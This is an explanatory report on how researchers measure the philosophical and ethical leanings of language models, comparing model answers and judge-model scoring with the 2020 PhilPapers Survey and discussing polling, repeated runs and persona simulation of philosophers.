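# Measured philosophical and ethical leanings of language models and of the models that judge them

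## The philosophers' survey, the dilemmas and the judge models

Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, answer philosophical questions. They also grade writing, including that of other language models, and developers use the grades in training. In both roles, a model can have a leaning, which here means a tendency to give, defend or reward one answer to a contested question more often than other answers. A model can have a leaning whether or not it has beliefs.

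Suppose a developer wants a model to write better philosophy essays. For one prompt, the model writes an essay defending consequentialism, the view that the rightness of an act depends only on its outcomes, and another attacking it. Careful readers would call the two equally good, but a second model gives the defence 8 out of 10 and the attack 7. Training then makes the first model more likely to produce text like the higher-scoring essay. The scores don't show how much of the extra point came from the essay's quality and how much from its conclusion, so training reinforces both. Each adjustment is tiny, but training makes thousands of them, and the model could end up arguing for consequentialism more often than before, even though nobody intended it to.

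Whether anything like this happens depends on facts about models that researchers can measure, but they need a baseline to compare the measurements with. For philosophical questions, the obvious baseline is what philosophers say.

### The 2020 PhilPapers Survey

The philosophers David Bourget and David Chalmers ran the first survey for PhilPapers, an online index of philosophical writing, in 2009, with 931 philosophers and 30 questions. They ran a larger edition from 15 October to 16 November 2020. Bourget and Chalmers (2023), in *Philosophers on Philosophy*, report that they invited 7,685 people. Of these, 6,112 held regular posts in philosophy departments in Australia, Canada, Ireland, New Zealand, the UK or the US. The other 1,573 worked in other countries and had published in English. Of those invited, 1,785 (23 percent) completed the survey.

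The 2020 edition has 100 questions. All respondents got 40 of them, and each of the other 60 went to a random sixth of respondents, so each person got at least 50. Respondents could choose to answer more, and 925 answered all 100. About half the questions concern metaphysics and the theory of knowledge, and about 30 concern ethics, politics and other questions of value.

Philosophers could "accept" an answer or merely "lean toward" it, and the published percentages add the two together. They could also say that they were undecided or that they had a problem with the question. For example, PhilPapers' *Moral motivation* question asks whether a person can sincerely make a moral judgment without feeling any motivation to act on it. Of 1,429 respondents, about 12 percent called themselves agnostic or undecided, 6 percent found the question too unclear to answer, and just under 2 percent said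 that there was no fact of the matter. A researcher who makes a language model choose between two options rules out all of these responses, and should not expect its answers to closely match the philosophers'.

Respondents could also endorse several answers to the same question. This matters most for normative ethics, the study of what makes acts right or wrong, where 15 percent gave a combined answer. Virtue ethics has 37 percent support counting everyone who endorsed it, and 25 percent counting only those who endorsed nothing else.

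The table gives the inclusive figures from *Philosophers on Philosophy* for four questions, so a row can add up to more than 100. The numbers of respondents come from PhilPapers' *Survey Results*. Moral realism is the view that some moral facts do not depend on what anyone thinks. Physicalism about the mind is the view that the mind is wholly physical. The question on eating animals is about what is permissible in ordinary circumstances. Omnivorism is the view that eating both meat and other animal products is permissible, vegetarianism that only eating the other products is, and veganism that neither is.

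| Question | Accept or lean toward | Other | Respondents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normative ethics | virtue ethics 37.0%, deontology 32.1%, consequentialism 30.6% | 18.2% | 1,741 |
| Meta-ethics | moral realism 62.1%, moral anti-realism 26.1% | 11.8% | 1,719 |
| Mind | physicalism 51.9%, non-physicalism 32.1% | 15.9% | 1,733 |
| Eating animals | omnivorism 48.0%, vegetarianism 26.5%, veganism 18.4% | 9.9% | 1,764 |

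Philosophers are split almost evenly on normative ethics, but about six in ten favor moral realism. Agreeing with philosophers is therefore different from having no leaning. A model that defended moral realism in six out of ten answers would match the profession but still lean towards realism.

The "Other" column can mislead anyone who compares a model's hedged answers with the philosophers'. For normative ethics, the PhilPapers website gives "Other" as 33.8 percent, almost twice the figure in the table, because the website counts combined answers in that category and the paper does not.

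On some questions, specialists answer differently from respondents as a whole. A blog post, *2020 PhilPapers Survey Results*, breaks the answers down by field, mostly for 100 departments that Bourget and Chalmers had chosen for comparison with 2009. In those departments, 74 percent of normative ethicists favour moral realism, against 62 percent of all philosophers, and 46 percent favour deontology, against 37 percent. Philosophers of mind favour physicalism at nearly the same rate as all philosophers (60 percent against 59), but 78 percent of philosophers of cognitive science favour it. Among applied ethicists, 41 percent support veganism, against 21 percent of all philosophers. Some of these groups are small (there are 64 applied ethicists), so a few people can noticeably change a percentage.

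The choice of departments also affects the results. Among all who took the survey, Bourget and Chalmers find that 48.7 percent of normative ethicists favour vegetarianism or veganism, only slightly more than the 44.9 percent of respondents generally. Support is a good deal higher among normative ethicists in the 100 departments, where 27 percent favour vegetarianism and 31 percent veganism. A comparison of a model with "expert opinion" is therefore hard to interpret without knowing which experts were surveyed.

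Bourget and Chalmers say that their survey might offer some guidance about what is true if philosophy tends to converge on the truth. They are not sure that it does, so they don't claim that the survey offers such guidance. The respondents were also self-selected. When Bourget and Chalmers corrected for gender and field, few results moved by more than three percentage points, but they could not correct for differences they had no data on.

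In *Editors' thoughts*, Bourget and Chalmers accept the common complaints that the survey's answer options were often neither exclusive nor exhaustive, and that its questions were skewed towards certain traditions. They looked for questions from outside analytic philosophy, the style that dominates English-speaking departments, but found few that enough of their respondents would recognise. The baseline is therefore the opinion of mostly analytic, English-publishing academics in 2020, on questions familiar to them. It is still much better than a researcher's own sense of where the middle lies.

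### The moral theories and the two trolley cases

Consequentialism holds that whether an act is right depends only on its outcomes. Deontology holds that some duties and prohibitions bind us even when breaking them would have better outcomes. Virtue ethics starts from character and holds that the right act is roughly what an honest, just and kind person would do in the situation. Contractualism holds that an act is wrong when it violates principles that nobody could reasonably reject as a basis for living together.

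The theories often recommend the same act for different reasons. Suppose someone has promised to repay a loan. A consequentialist would point to the good effects of repayment and trust, a deontologist to the promise itself, a virtue ethicist to honesty, and a contractualist to the fact that nobody could reasonably accept a rule that lets borrowers keep the money when it suits them. This makes a model's leanings hard to infer from ordinary advice. Advice to repay the loan doesn't show which theory the model favours, though the reasons it gives might.

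The first three theories are the options in the survey's question on normative ethics. The list in PhilPapers' *Survey questions* omits contractualism, so a contractualist had to write it in or choose the closest option. Anyone who classifies a language model's essays by the same three options will also have no category for contractualism.

Philosophers use invented cases to show where the theories differ, and the best known involve a runaway trolley. In the switch case, the trolley is heading for five people, and a bystander can turn it onto a side track where it will kill one. The survey's wording is "five straight ahead, one on side track, turn requires switching, what ought one do?" In the footbridge case, the bystander stands on a bridge above the track, next to a man whose body would stop the trolley. The survey's wording is "pushing man off bridge will save five on track below, what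 ought one do?"

Both are sacrificial dilemmas, cases in which harming one person would save several others. The numbers of dead and saved are the same in each, so someone who counts only deaths must treat them alike. But 63 percent of philosophers would have the bystander switch the trolley to the side track, and 22 percent would have the bystander push the man. A deontologist can explain the difference by saying that pushing the man uses him as a means to save the others, while switching the trolley does not use the person on the side track.

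Both questions ask what one *ought* to do. Elsewhere the survey asks what the respondent *would* do, as with the experience machine, an imagined device that supplies a lifetime of pleasant illusions. Bourget and Chalmers kept "would you enter?" because the philosopher Robert Nozick had asked it that way, but they wonder whether "is it rational to enter?" would have been better. The two forms differ more for a language model than for a person, because "what would you do?" asks the model to predict its own conduct in a situation it will never be in.

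### Judge models, reward models and rubrics

A program can grade some of what language models produce, for example by comparing the answer to a sum with the right answer or by running code to see whether it passes its tests. Reinforcement learning is a kind of training in which a model produces text, receives a score (the reward) and becomes more likely to produce text that scores well. These checks can supply the score directly. An essay on free will has no answer key, so its score has to come from another source. *Rubrics on Trial* (2026) makes the more general point that on open-ended tasks, a single check for correctness is often not enough to establish how good a response is.

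One source is a reward model, which developers train on preference data (pairs of texts with a label for the better one) to output a single score for any text. People or a language model can supply the labels. *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026) describes how a language model can either label these pairs or provide the rewards directly while another model trains.

A judge model is a language model that developers prompt to score or compare texts. Either a reward model or a judge model can introduce a leaning. A reward model may pick one up from the people who labelled its training pairs, while a judge model keeps any it acquired in its own training.

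Judges commonly score a text against a rubric, a written list of criteria that are often weighted. *Rubrics as Rewards* (2025) presents checklist-style rubrics as a way to train models where no automatic check exists. In the version that *From Judgment Quality to Downstream Utility* (2026) describes, the judge sees the task, the response and one criterion at a time, and returns true or false for each criterion. The reward is essentially the weight of the criteria the response meets, as a share of the total weight.

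A rubric limits how much a judge model's leanings can affect its scores, but they can still have some effect. In a rubric for the essay on consequentialism, "defines its terms" would leave the judge little latitude. "Answers the strongest objection" would leave more, because consequentialists and their critics disagree about which objection is strongest. *Autorubric* (2026) notes that rewards from a rubric are interpretable but, unlike programmatic checks, can't be verified deterministically. The judging is cheap, though, at about 12 dollars for 50 training steps in the paper's demonstration.

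Developers sometimes write the rubric for a judge with limited ability. In *Efficiently Aligning Language Models with Online Natural Language Feedback* (2026), the task is to write a short story of about 1,000 words, and a prompt instructs a model to turn an expert's scores into a rubric that a weak grader can follow. According to the prompt, the expert and the weak grader need to agree only on "advantage", or how a story fares relative to other attempts, not on absolute scores. Harsh marking does little harm when a judge applies it to every essay, since their order stays the same, but it changes the order when the judge applies it only to essays that defend one position. The relevant measure is therefore the judge lean, the difference between the scores a judge gives to two texts of equal quality that defend different positions.

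Rubrics for philosophical argument already exist. *Character Training for Risk-Averse Agents* (2026) uses a dataset of 287 argumentative positions and 763 critiques of them by human writers. A human rater scored each critique from 0 to 1 on seven dimensions: overall quality, centrality, strength, correctness, clarity, dead weight and whether it sticks to a single issue. The scores for clarity and dead weight seem fairly safe from the rater's own views. But a rater who finds a position obviously true will probably rate a critique of it as less strong and less correct, without feeling unfair. *Training a Conceptual Reasoning Judge* fine-tunes a language model to rate critiques as human experts do, with reward models as a later aim. Fine-tuning mostly helped the judge spot poor critiques, many of them written by models. It is less clear how much it helped the judge rate good critiques, where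 a leaning would be hardest to tell from a sound verdict.

The imagined case of the two essays also has a close counterpart in practice. In *Consistency Is Not Validity* (2026), a judge model assesses moral arguments on 15 dimensions of quality and gives four verdicts, of which only the one on overall quality enters the reward. The judge agreed with each of three human experts about as well as the experts agreed with one another, or better. This is reasonable evidence that it can assess quality, but it does not establish whether the judge favours a moral theory, because the judge could match the experts on most pairs and still favour one theory in close cases, or it could share a bias with the experts.

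There is better evidence that judges have some systematic preferences, and that these matter. *Aligning Autoresearch* (2026) took good academic papers, removed one section from each, and had models rewrite it. Judge models that compared the two versions preferred the model's text to the expert's in 63.5 to 84.6 percent of cases, depending on the writer and the set-up. With a standard rubric, the model's text won every time, so the rubric made things worse in that experiment. The experiment concerns who wrote a text rather than which view it defends, so it shows only that a judge can prefer something other than quality. *Judging the Judges* (2026) held the rubric fixed, changed the judge, and found that the choice of judge meaningfully affected the trained model.

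### Answers, conduct and rewards

"The model leans towards vegetarianism" could mean at least three things. The model might tend to say no when asked whether eating meat is permissible. It might plan mostly meatless meals when someone asks for a week of dinner recipes without mentioning diet. Or, as a judge, it might score a vegetarian's essay higher than an equally good essay by an omnivore.

A model's stated views can differ from how it scores essays and how it carries out other tasks. Training a model to stay neutral when people ask for its opinion does not necessarily change how it scores essays. A model may also say that vegetarianism has the better arguments and then plan a week of meals with meat, because most recipes in its training data contain meat. People also eat in ways that conflict with what they profess. One can ask a person which of the two reflects their considered view,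 but it is unclear whether that question has an answer for a model.

Putting the PhilPapers questions to a model measures its answers, but the worry about the two essays concerns the rewards it gives as a judge. Inferring one from the other requires evidence that they go together. Rewards are also harder to measure than survey answers, because testing a judge for a lean requires two texts of equal quality, and someone has to decide that they are equal. If philosophers decide, their own leanings also affect the result. A panel that reflected the survey would have more than twice as many moral realists as anti-realists.

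## Asking models the PhilPapers questions

The simplest way to learn which answers a model favors is to ask it the survey's questions. People have done this since 2022, usually on a small scale, and at first the models often refused to answer.

*What does AI believe in?* describes a December 2022 experiment with four OpenAI models, the strongest being text-davinci-003, a version of GPT-3. The experimenter asked the models the 30 questions from the 2009 survey, for example, "Which stance about free will is more persuasive: compatibilism, libertarianism, or no free will?" (Compatibilists think people can act freely even if earlier events determine everything they do. Libertarians think that people act freely and that earlier events do not determine everything.) When a model replied that no stance was more persuasive, the experimenter asked which was more "rationally justified" instead.

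Changing the wording sometimes changed the answer. When asked which view of the mind was more persuasive, text-davinci-003 did not choose between physicalism and its rival, but when asked which was more rationally justified, it chose physicalism. On more than a third of the questions, including those on God, moral realism and normative ethics, it gave no definite answer to either wording. Another question was about philosophical zombies, which are physically identical to us but lack consciousness. The model apparently answered about the zombies of fiction instead. When the experimenter added the word "philosophical", its answer on persuasiveness changed from "metaphysically possible" to "inconceivable".

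The paper reports that text-davinci-003 matched the philosophers on 53 percent of the questions, or 90 percent if every non-answer counts as a match. The 90 percent figure is of little use because it treats a refusal as agreement. The 53 percent figure is also less impressive than it sounds, because the paper lists only ten views that the model and most philosophers shared, a third of the questions. The other matches seem to come from questions on which neither had a definite answer. The paper calls its data speculative and warns that rewording a question might change the answer.

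### Five models in January 2025

Two years later, models had mostly stopped refusing to answer. *How different LLMs answered PhilPapers 2020 survey*, an informal poll from January 2025, put 40 questions to DeepSeek-R1, GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Gemini 1.5 and Grok-2. The prompt was "How would you answer these philosophical questions if you had opinions on them?"

The "if" probably helped, because it lets a model answer without claiming to have opinions. It also makes the answers harder to interpret, because a model could give the views it would defend in an essay or the views it predicts an opinionated chatbot would have, which may differ.

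The table shows how four of the models answered five questions, next to the most popular answer to each among philosophers. The experience machine question is whether one would enter a machine that produces pleasant illusions, and PhilPapers received 1,642 answers to it.

| Question | GPT-4o | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Gemini 1.5 | Grok-2 | Philosophers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Meta-ethics | moral realism | moral realism | moral realism | moral realism | 62.1% moral realism |
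| Mind | physicalism | physicalism | physicalism | physicalism | 51.9% physicalism |
| Experience machine | no | no | no | no | 76.9% no |
| Normative ethics | virtue ethics | virtue ethics | consequentialism and deontology | consequentialism | 37.0% virtue ethics |
| Eating animals | veganism | vegetarianism | omnivorism, with reservations | omnivorism | 48.0% omnivorism |

DeepSeek-R1 also chose moral realism and physicalism, and all five models chose compatibilism about free will. Five philosophers picked at random from the survey would all favour moral realism about 9 percent of the time, and would all favour physicalism about 4 percent of the time. The models therefore agree more than one would expect from five philosophers, at least on these questions. The four models in the table gave the same answer to 24 of the 40 questions, if a hedged answer counts as the view it leans towards.

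The models disagreed on normative ethics. DeepSeek-R1 chose deontology, so the five models covered all three of the survey's theories. There is also no sign of a shared leaning on eating meat. Two of the four models in the table chose vegetarianism or veganism, compared with about 45 percent of philosophers.

Of the four models, Grok-2 disagreed with the others most often. It differed on whether names have a meaning beyond the thing they refer to, whether laws of nature are more than regular patterns, and whether truths that hold by definition are really distinct from other truths. It agreed with the others on topics where its maker's reputation might suggest a difference, calling race a social category and choosing egalitarianism in political philosophy.

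The poll includes only one set of answers from each model, so its results don't show which answers might have changed in a second run.

### Repeated runs in 2026

An informal 2026 poll dealt with this by giving each model the survey five times at default settings. The models included Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.2, which were then new, and older ones such as GPT-4o and Grok 3. The pollster published the answers on a dashboard that lets readers pool several models' answers and compare them with the philosophers'.

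The largest gap between models and philosophers was in metaontology, the study of what we are doing when we ask whether something exists. The models chose deflationary realism in 83 percent of answers, while 28 percent of philosophers favour it. Deflationary realism holds that such questions have true answers, but not deep ones. For example, if there are three cups on the table, then the number of cups is three, so numbers exist, and no further investigation is needed.

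The question on race ranked close behind. The survey asks whether to preserve, revise or eliminate racial categories, and 83 percent of the models' answers favored revising them, compared with 32 percent for philosophers. Unlike philosophers, the models also treated race and gender alike.

The third gap was over the hard problem of consciousness, the problem of explaining why brain processes come with any experience at all. Ninety percent of the models' answers were that there is such a problem, and 62 percent of philosophers agree. This view is compatible with the physicalism of the 2025 models. All five of those models gave the answer that zombies are conceivable but not metaphysically possible, and someone with that position can believe the mind is wholly physical and still accept that there is a hard problem.

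In 2025, all five models accepted a priori knowledge in every run. This is knowledge that does not depend on experience, such as knowledge of mathematics. In 2022, text-davinci-003 gave the same answer. The pollster wondered whether this was because models arguably have no sense data. A more mundane explanation is that the text they learn from usually treats mathematics this way.

The models favored moral generalism, the view that morality rests on general principles that hold across cases, less than philosophers did. The pollster guessed that this was because developers train models on many particular cases with no clear principle behind them. That is plausible, but the poll cannot test it, because doing so would require comparing the same model before and after the relevant training.

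Philosophers lean towards the view that there is a lot of philosophical knowledge, and the models towards the view that there is only a little, which is the middle option between none and a lot. The models' answers on race and ontology are also middle options. Revising race categories lies between preserving and eliminating them, and deflationary realism lies between heavyweight realism (the view that there are deep facts about what exists) and denying that there are such facts. Compatibilism and the models' view of zombies are also compromises of a sort. So some of the gaps may come from a general preference for moderate options rather than from particular views about race or ontology. This would be easy to check by rewriting the questions so that a different answer looks like the compromise. But such a preference could not explain the results on a priori knowledge or the hard problem, where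 the choice is between yes and no.

Some answers also varied between runs. When asked whether it would choose immortality, GPT-4o said no in four runs out of five, so a single run could have recorded the opposite answer.

### Freeborn's poll and the effective altruists

David Freeborn, a philosopher at Northeastern University's London campus, also gave the 2020 survey to a range of models. In Northeastern's *What Philosophical Views do AIs Take?*, he says most of them "often agree with each other, even when the philosophers tend to disagree". This surprised him because companies market some of the models, such as Claude and Grok, as quite different from each other. A related narrowing of views appears when researchers have models imitate particular philosophers.

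Freeborn also found that the models favoured veganism or vegetarianism over omnivorism. They preferred reasons to value as the most basic normative concept. Someone who puts reasons first explains what is good in terms of what we have reason to want or do, while someone who puts value first explains those reasons in terms of what is good. The article gives no percentages for these results, so readers cannot tell how strongly the models favoured vegetarian answers.

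The result on meat differs from that in the 2025 poll, where the models split. Newer models may have different leanings, or Freeborn may have asked the question differently. Nobody can tell which without giving both sets of models the same prompt.

Freeborn adds that the models' answers tend to match "Bayesian rationalist" and "effective altruist" clusters of beliefs. Bayesian rationalists try to reason in probabilities and update them on evidence. Effective altruism is a movement that tries to work out, often with numbers, where money or work does the most good. Its supporters tend to recommend cheap, well-tested health programmes in poor countries, reducing suffering on farms, and preventing catastrophes, including those caused by AI.

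An informal test from 9 May 2026 gives some independent support for the second half of that remark. The tester put two questions to seven models in ten set-ups, running GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3 more than once with different amounts of computation per answer. The first question was "If you had some money to give away, where would you give it?" In five of the ten answers, the model reasoned as an effective altruist would, and two of those five named the movement. Two of the remaining answers mentioned one of its frameworks or organisations with approval. The other three did neither, but still put effective health programmes first or second.

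The second question was about the best jobs, "morally speaking". The models usually hedged until the tester added that people disagree and told them to choose anyway. Seven of the ten answers then reasoned from effective altruist principles, and the other three drew on the movement's work. Seven recommended earning to give, but only as a fourth or fifth choice. Earning to give means taking a well-paid job to donate much of the salary. The tendency was no stronger in Claude than in ChatGPT or Gemini, which counts against the idea that one company put it there on purpose.

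Animals came up much less often than one would expect from Freeborn's result, in three of the ten answers about money and one of the ten about jobs. A model that calls eating meat impermissible does not necessarily mention animals when it has money to give away.

How far should one trust this test? The tester scored the answers alone, lives in the San Francisco Bay Area, where the movement is strong, and used chat apps that may have picked up on his location or settings. But someone else repeated the question about money through a service that bypasses the chat apps and saw the same pattern. The tester's mother, who gives mostly to local and Catholic charities, asked in her own words. With her, Claude still reasoned like an effective altruist, ChatGPT only borrowed from the movement, and Gemini did neither. (She used the free versions, so the models may also have been weaker.)

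A more serious objection is that hardly anyone asks where to give money in general. Most people start from something specific, like an illness in the family or an appeal from their church. Effective altruists wrote much of the careful work on the general question, so a model that merely gave the most common good answer would sound like an effective altruist. The critic who raised this objection tried a different prompt, describing a parent whose son had just been to hospital and who now felt they should do more for families with fewer options. In a couple of attempts, Gemini's answers contained no effective altruism.

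Other attempts fell in between. When someone asked about their tzedakah (the Jewish duty to give), Claude and ChatGPT gave mostly traditional advice, with a paragraph or an option about the most cost-effective charities in the world. So the leaning seems to depend a good deal on how abstract the question is. This offers little reassurance to a developer who trains a model on philosophy essays, since their questions are nearly always abstract.

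### Five runs are not five philosophers

The 77 percent of philosophers who say they would not enter the experience machine are separate people, each with their own education and reasons. Five runs of a model all come from one respondent, so the percentage of runs that give the same answer measures how stable the model's output is.

A percentage pooled across several models combines disagreement between models with variation in each model's own answers. The 83 percent for deflationary realism could arise because five in six models always choose it and the rest never do, or because every model chooses it about five times in six. Telling these cases apart requires separate results for each model.

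The way a pollster summarises the runs can distort the results even more. Suppose ten models all lean mildly towards yes on a question, answering yes in 60 percent of runs and no in the other 40. The table shows what three pollsters would report.

| What the pollster counts | Expected share for "yes" |
|---|---|
| every answer, from any number of runs | 60% |
| each model's most common answer over 1,000 runs | 100% |
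| each model's most common answer over five runs | 68% |

The second pollster has ten models with 600 or so yeses each, writes down "yes" ten times and announces that the models are unanimous. Nothing in the models has changed. The 400 or so noes from each have simply dropped out of the count. A pollster who sets the temperature to zero could get the same result without discarding anything. (Temperature controls how often a model picks a word other than the likeliest one, and at zero it nearly always picks the likeliest.)

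The third pollster makes the opposite mistake. A model that answers yes 60 percent of the time has a 35 percent chance of giving exactly three yeses in five runs, a 26 percent chance of giving four and an 8 percent chance of giving five. It therefore gives a yes majority about 68 percent of the time, so among ten such models, around three will appear to lean towards no. The pollster might then look for differences in how the companies trained them, even though all ten behave the same way.

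Five runs are also too few to tell a mild leaning from a strong one. A model that gives an answer 55 percent of the time will give it in all five runs in one poll out of twenty. The result on a priori knowledge is much firmer, because several models all gave the same answer in every run.

A 60:40 leaning in a model differs from a 60:40 split among philosophers. In a department with such a split, a student can find someone who has spent years defending the minority view. Ten models that each answer yes 60 percent of the time all offer the student the same mild preference. If an app shows only the most likely answer, the student will never see the other one.

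### How much newer models agree

For models released since June 2026, the closest evidence comes from a different questionnaire. *Worldviews in Large Language Models* (Lopez-Sola, Chandaria and Laukkonen, 2026) tested eight models from six companies, including GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5, on 42 multiple-choice questions about human nature, knowledge, morality and reality. Each model answered every question ten times, with each question in a separate conversation. The options appeared in a new order each time, which matters because models can favour an option for its place in the list.

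Unlike the earlier polls, their design can compare disagreement between models with disagreement between runs of the same model. Two runs of the same model gave different answers to 13 percent of the questions on average, and runs of two different models gave different answers to 22 percent. Asking the same model again therefore produced more than half as much disagreement as asking a different model. Claude Opus 5 was the most consistent, with different answers to 5 percent of the questions. DeepSeek V4 Flash was the least consistent, with 21 percent, so its single answers are a poor guide to its leanings.

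The eight models were unanimous on 53 of the questionnaire's 119 possible answers. This overstates their agreement, because an answer that no model chose also counts as unanimous. If all eight models pick the same one of three options, that adds three to the total. There are no human results for comparison, so the count does not show whether people would agree less.

A second questionnaire in the same study is better evidence for Freeborn's claim that models agree more than people do. It measures how good, safe, enticing and alive someone thinks the world is, and 5,171 adults had already taken it. The models' scores were closer together than the adults' scores. On average, the models also rated the world lower than the adults did on all four scales.

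Models from rival companies may agree so much because, as Lopez-Sola and colleagues point out, they share training text and methods. Eight models therefore provide less information than eight unrelated respondents would. The researchers also gave the second questionnaire to two versions of Meta's Llama 3.1 70B, one trained only to predict text and one trained further to be an assistant. The first version scored within the human range on three of the four scales and just below it on the fourth. The assistant scored clearly lower on three. This suggests that the later training moved the answers away from the human range and may be one source of the agreement between models, but one pair of models is not enough to tell which part of the training did it or whether other companies' models changed in the same way.

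The same eight models also changed their answers depending on their instructions and the preceding conversation. When their only instruction was "You are a philosopher", they became more likely to say that reality is spiritual, so assigning that role may change a survey's results. Six of the models took the questionnaires again after a long open-ended conversation with a copy of themselves, and they endorsed moral relativism more often than before. Freeborn warns that models may change their stated views under conversational pressure, though nobody was pressing them in these conversations.

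A multiple-choice survey also leaves out the reasons for an answer. *Agreement Is Not Alignment* (2026) had human annotators and language models judge ethical cases and then select the moral grounds for their judgments. People and models often reached the same verdict while relying on different principles. They differed most over the duties and prohibitions that a deontologist would cite, where the average overlap between the principles they selected was 0.235 on a scale from 0 (none in common) to 1 (identical). The leading models' choices of grounds were more similar to each other than the human annotators' choices were, which fits with Freeborn's finding.

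## Simulating 277 individual philosophers

A developer who worries about a judge model's own leaning might tell it to mark an essay as a panel of philosophers would. This is a form of persona simulation, in which the model answers as a described person would, whereas the polls asked for its own answer. Social scientists call it silicon sampling when the simulated people stand in for survey respondents. A simulated panel can fairly replace a real one only if the model reproduces both the philosophers' most popular views and their disagreements.

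Shi and Haupt (2026), in *The Collapse of Heterogeneity in Silicon Philosophers*, simulated 277 real philosophers who list their views on PhilPeople, an online directory. Each philosopher's prompt gave their employer, doctorate, up to five specialisms and up to eight other interests, but none of their views. A model then answered the 100 questions of the 2020 PhilPapers Survey as that philosopher, with replies such as "Accept: physicalism".

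Shi and Haupt tested seven models: GPT-5.1, GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5, three small open models (Llama 3.1 8B, Mistral 7B and Qwen 3 4B), and a version of Llama that they had trained further on philosophers' answers. They coded each answer, human or simulated, as 0 for reject, 0.25 for lean against, 0.5 for agnostic, 0.75 for lean toward and 1 for accept.

### Less disagreement and stronger stereotypes

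Variance measures how widely the answers to a question spread. It is the average squared distance from the mean, so it is 0 if everyone gives the same answer and 0.25 if half accept a view and half reject it. If half lean toward the view and half lean against it, the variance is 0.0625. The real philosophers averaged about that, 0.062 per question, while the models averaged between 0.026 and 0.043. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had the most varied answers of any model, but it gave the same answer for every philosopher on ten questions, including how much philosophical knowledge there is.

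The gap between the philosophers and the models does not depend on how Shi and Haupt coded questions with more than two options. On their project page, they code these questions by a different rule and get 0.071 for the philosophers and 0.020 to 0.040 for the models.

The correlation between a philosopher's specialism and a view is 0 if the specialism doesn't help predict the view, and 1 if it predicts the view perfectly. The strongest such correlation that Shi and Haupt report is 0.29 in the full survey of 1,785 philosophers, 0.57 among their 277 philosophers, and 0.93 in GPT-5.1's answers. When a profile listed philosophy of biology, GPT-5.1 nearly always chose the biological view of personal identity, on which someone remains the same person for as long as the same living organism survives, but it rarely chose that view for other profiles.

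Neither human figure is a very good benchmark. The 0.57 is probably too high, because Shi and Haupt tested about 9,000 pairings of a background feature with a view, and the largest of that many correlations in a small sample will be high partly by luck. The 0.29 looks too low, because support for theism in the same survey is 60.8 points higher among philosophers of religion than among everyone else. A gap that size gives a correlation above 0.29 if more than about 4 percent of the respondents specialise in religion.

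Principal component analysis finds answers that go together. If philosophers who believe in God also tended to reject physicalism and accept libertarian free will, one scale from religious to secular would capture much of their disagreement. The analysis first finds the scale that captures the most variation, then the one that captures the most of what remains, and so on. For the human philosophers, the first six scales, or components, capture 22.4 percent of the variation, so knowing someone's views on a few big issues doesn't help much in guessing the rest. For the models, the first six capture 28 to 34 percent.

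The table gives all three measures for the sample of 277 philosophers and for each model.

| Respondents | Variance per question | Strongest link between background and view | Variation captured by six components |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human philosophers | 0.062 | 0.57 | 22.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.043 | 0.82 | 31.7% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.042 | 0.79 | 30.0% |
| Mistral 7B | 0.029 | 0.79 | 29.1% |
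| Qwen 3 4B | 0.028 | 0.66 | 29.5% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, trained further | 0.028 | 0.71 | 33.5% |
| GPT-4o | 0.027 | 0.89 | 28.0% |
| GPT-5.1 | 0.026 | 0.93 | 28.9% |

GPT-5.1 was probably the most capable of these models, but it had the least varied answers and the strongest link to a specialism.

A model can both stereotype people and make them too similar when it creates differences between groups but loses the disagreement within each group. One version of the study's abstract says that these specialist effects partly drive the loss of variety, while the April 2026 abstract of *The Collapse of Heterogeneity in Silicon Philosophers* says only that the two are associated. The weaker claim is safer, because giving each specialism its own answer would, if anything, increase the overall variance.

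### Four specialists in ancient philosophy

One of the survey's questions is about practical reason, the reasoning that guides action, and one of its options is the Aristotelian view. When the models simulated the philosophers' answers, specialists in ancient philosophy chose this view more often than other philosophers did, by an average of 68.9 percentage points. In the 277 philosophers' real answers, the difference was 1.9 points.

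The sample shows almost no such difference among the human philosophers, but it includes fewer than five specialists. With four, one person changing their mind would move the difference by 25 points. The full survey shows a difference of 26 points, so the models exaggerated a real tendency by a factor of more than two and a half, and the sample was too small to detect that tendency. Shi and Haupt acknowledge the small number of specialists. Their text calls the effect amplified, but their table lists it among the candidates for "spurious" effects.

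The biological view of personal identity is a better example of a stereotype. According to Shi and Haupt, the full survey reports no significant link between holding this view and specializing in philosophy of biology, but four of the models, including all three commercial ones, predicted a difference averaging 43 points. This is most likely because "biology" appears in the profile and "biological" in the answer. Something similar may have happened with logicism, the view that mathematics reduces to logic, which GPT-5.1 linked to specializing in logic with a correlation of 0.89.

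Mistral 7B's answer on consequentialism was strongly associated with whether the profile listed normative ethics (0.76). The paper gives the strength of this link but not its direction. Either way, a developer who asked Mistral for "an expert in normative ethics" would get nearly the same position on consequentialism every time, while real specialists in the field disagree about it.

### What temperature 0 hides

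All the models ran at temperature 0, so they nearly always gave their most likely answer. Shi and Haupt chose this setting to separate the models' knowledge from random variation in their output. But it removes variety even from the answers of a model with perfect knowledge of the philosophers.

Suppose 100 philosophers have similar profiles, and 60 of them accept moral realism while 40 reject it. A model that assigned the correct probability to each answer would still answer "accept" for all 100 at temperature 0, because that is the more likely answer for each philosopher. The variance would then be 0.24 for the philosophers and 0 for the model.

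The same setting inflates the links between specialisms and views. In the full survey, 77.8 percent of philosophers of religion favour theism, compared with about 17 percent of everyone else. A perfectly informed model giving its best guess would label every philosopher of religion a theist and everyone else a non-theist, a correlation of 1. GPT-5.1's correlation of 0.88 is therefore not evidence that it stereotypes philosophers of religion. Temperature could also explain much of the result on Aristotle, if his view is the most popular among specialists but not among others. It does not easily explain the result on personal identity, where specialists and other philosophers hold much the same views and the best guess should usually be the same for both.

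Shi and Haupt leave the question of how much variety would return at a higher temperature to later work, but a study of ordinary survey respondents suggests that not all of it would. Kumagae and Kaneko (2026), in *Silicon Samples Match the Answers but Not the Respondents*, simulated respondents to two US surveys with six models at their default settings, most of which allow random variation. They measured how far real people were from the most similar simulated person across 100 answers, concentrating on the people hardest to match. A score of 1 means the simulated people came as close as other real people did, and higher scores mean a worse match. The models scored 1.20 to 1.28 on one survey and 1.28 to 1.37 on the other.

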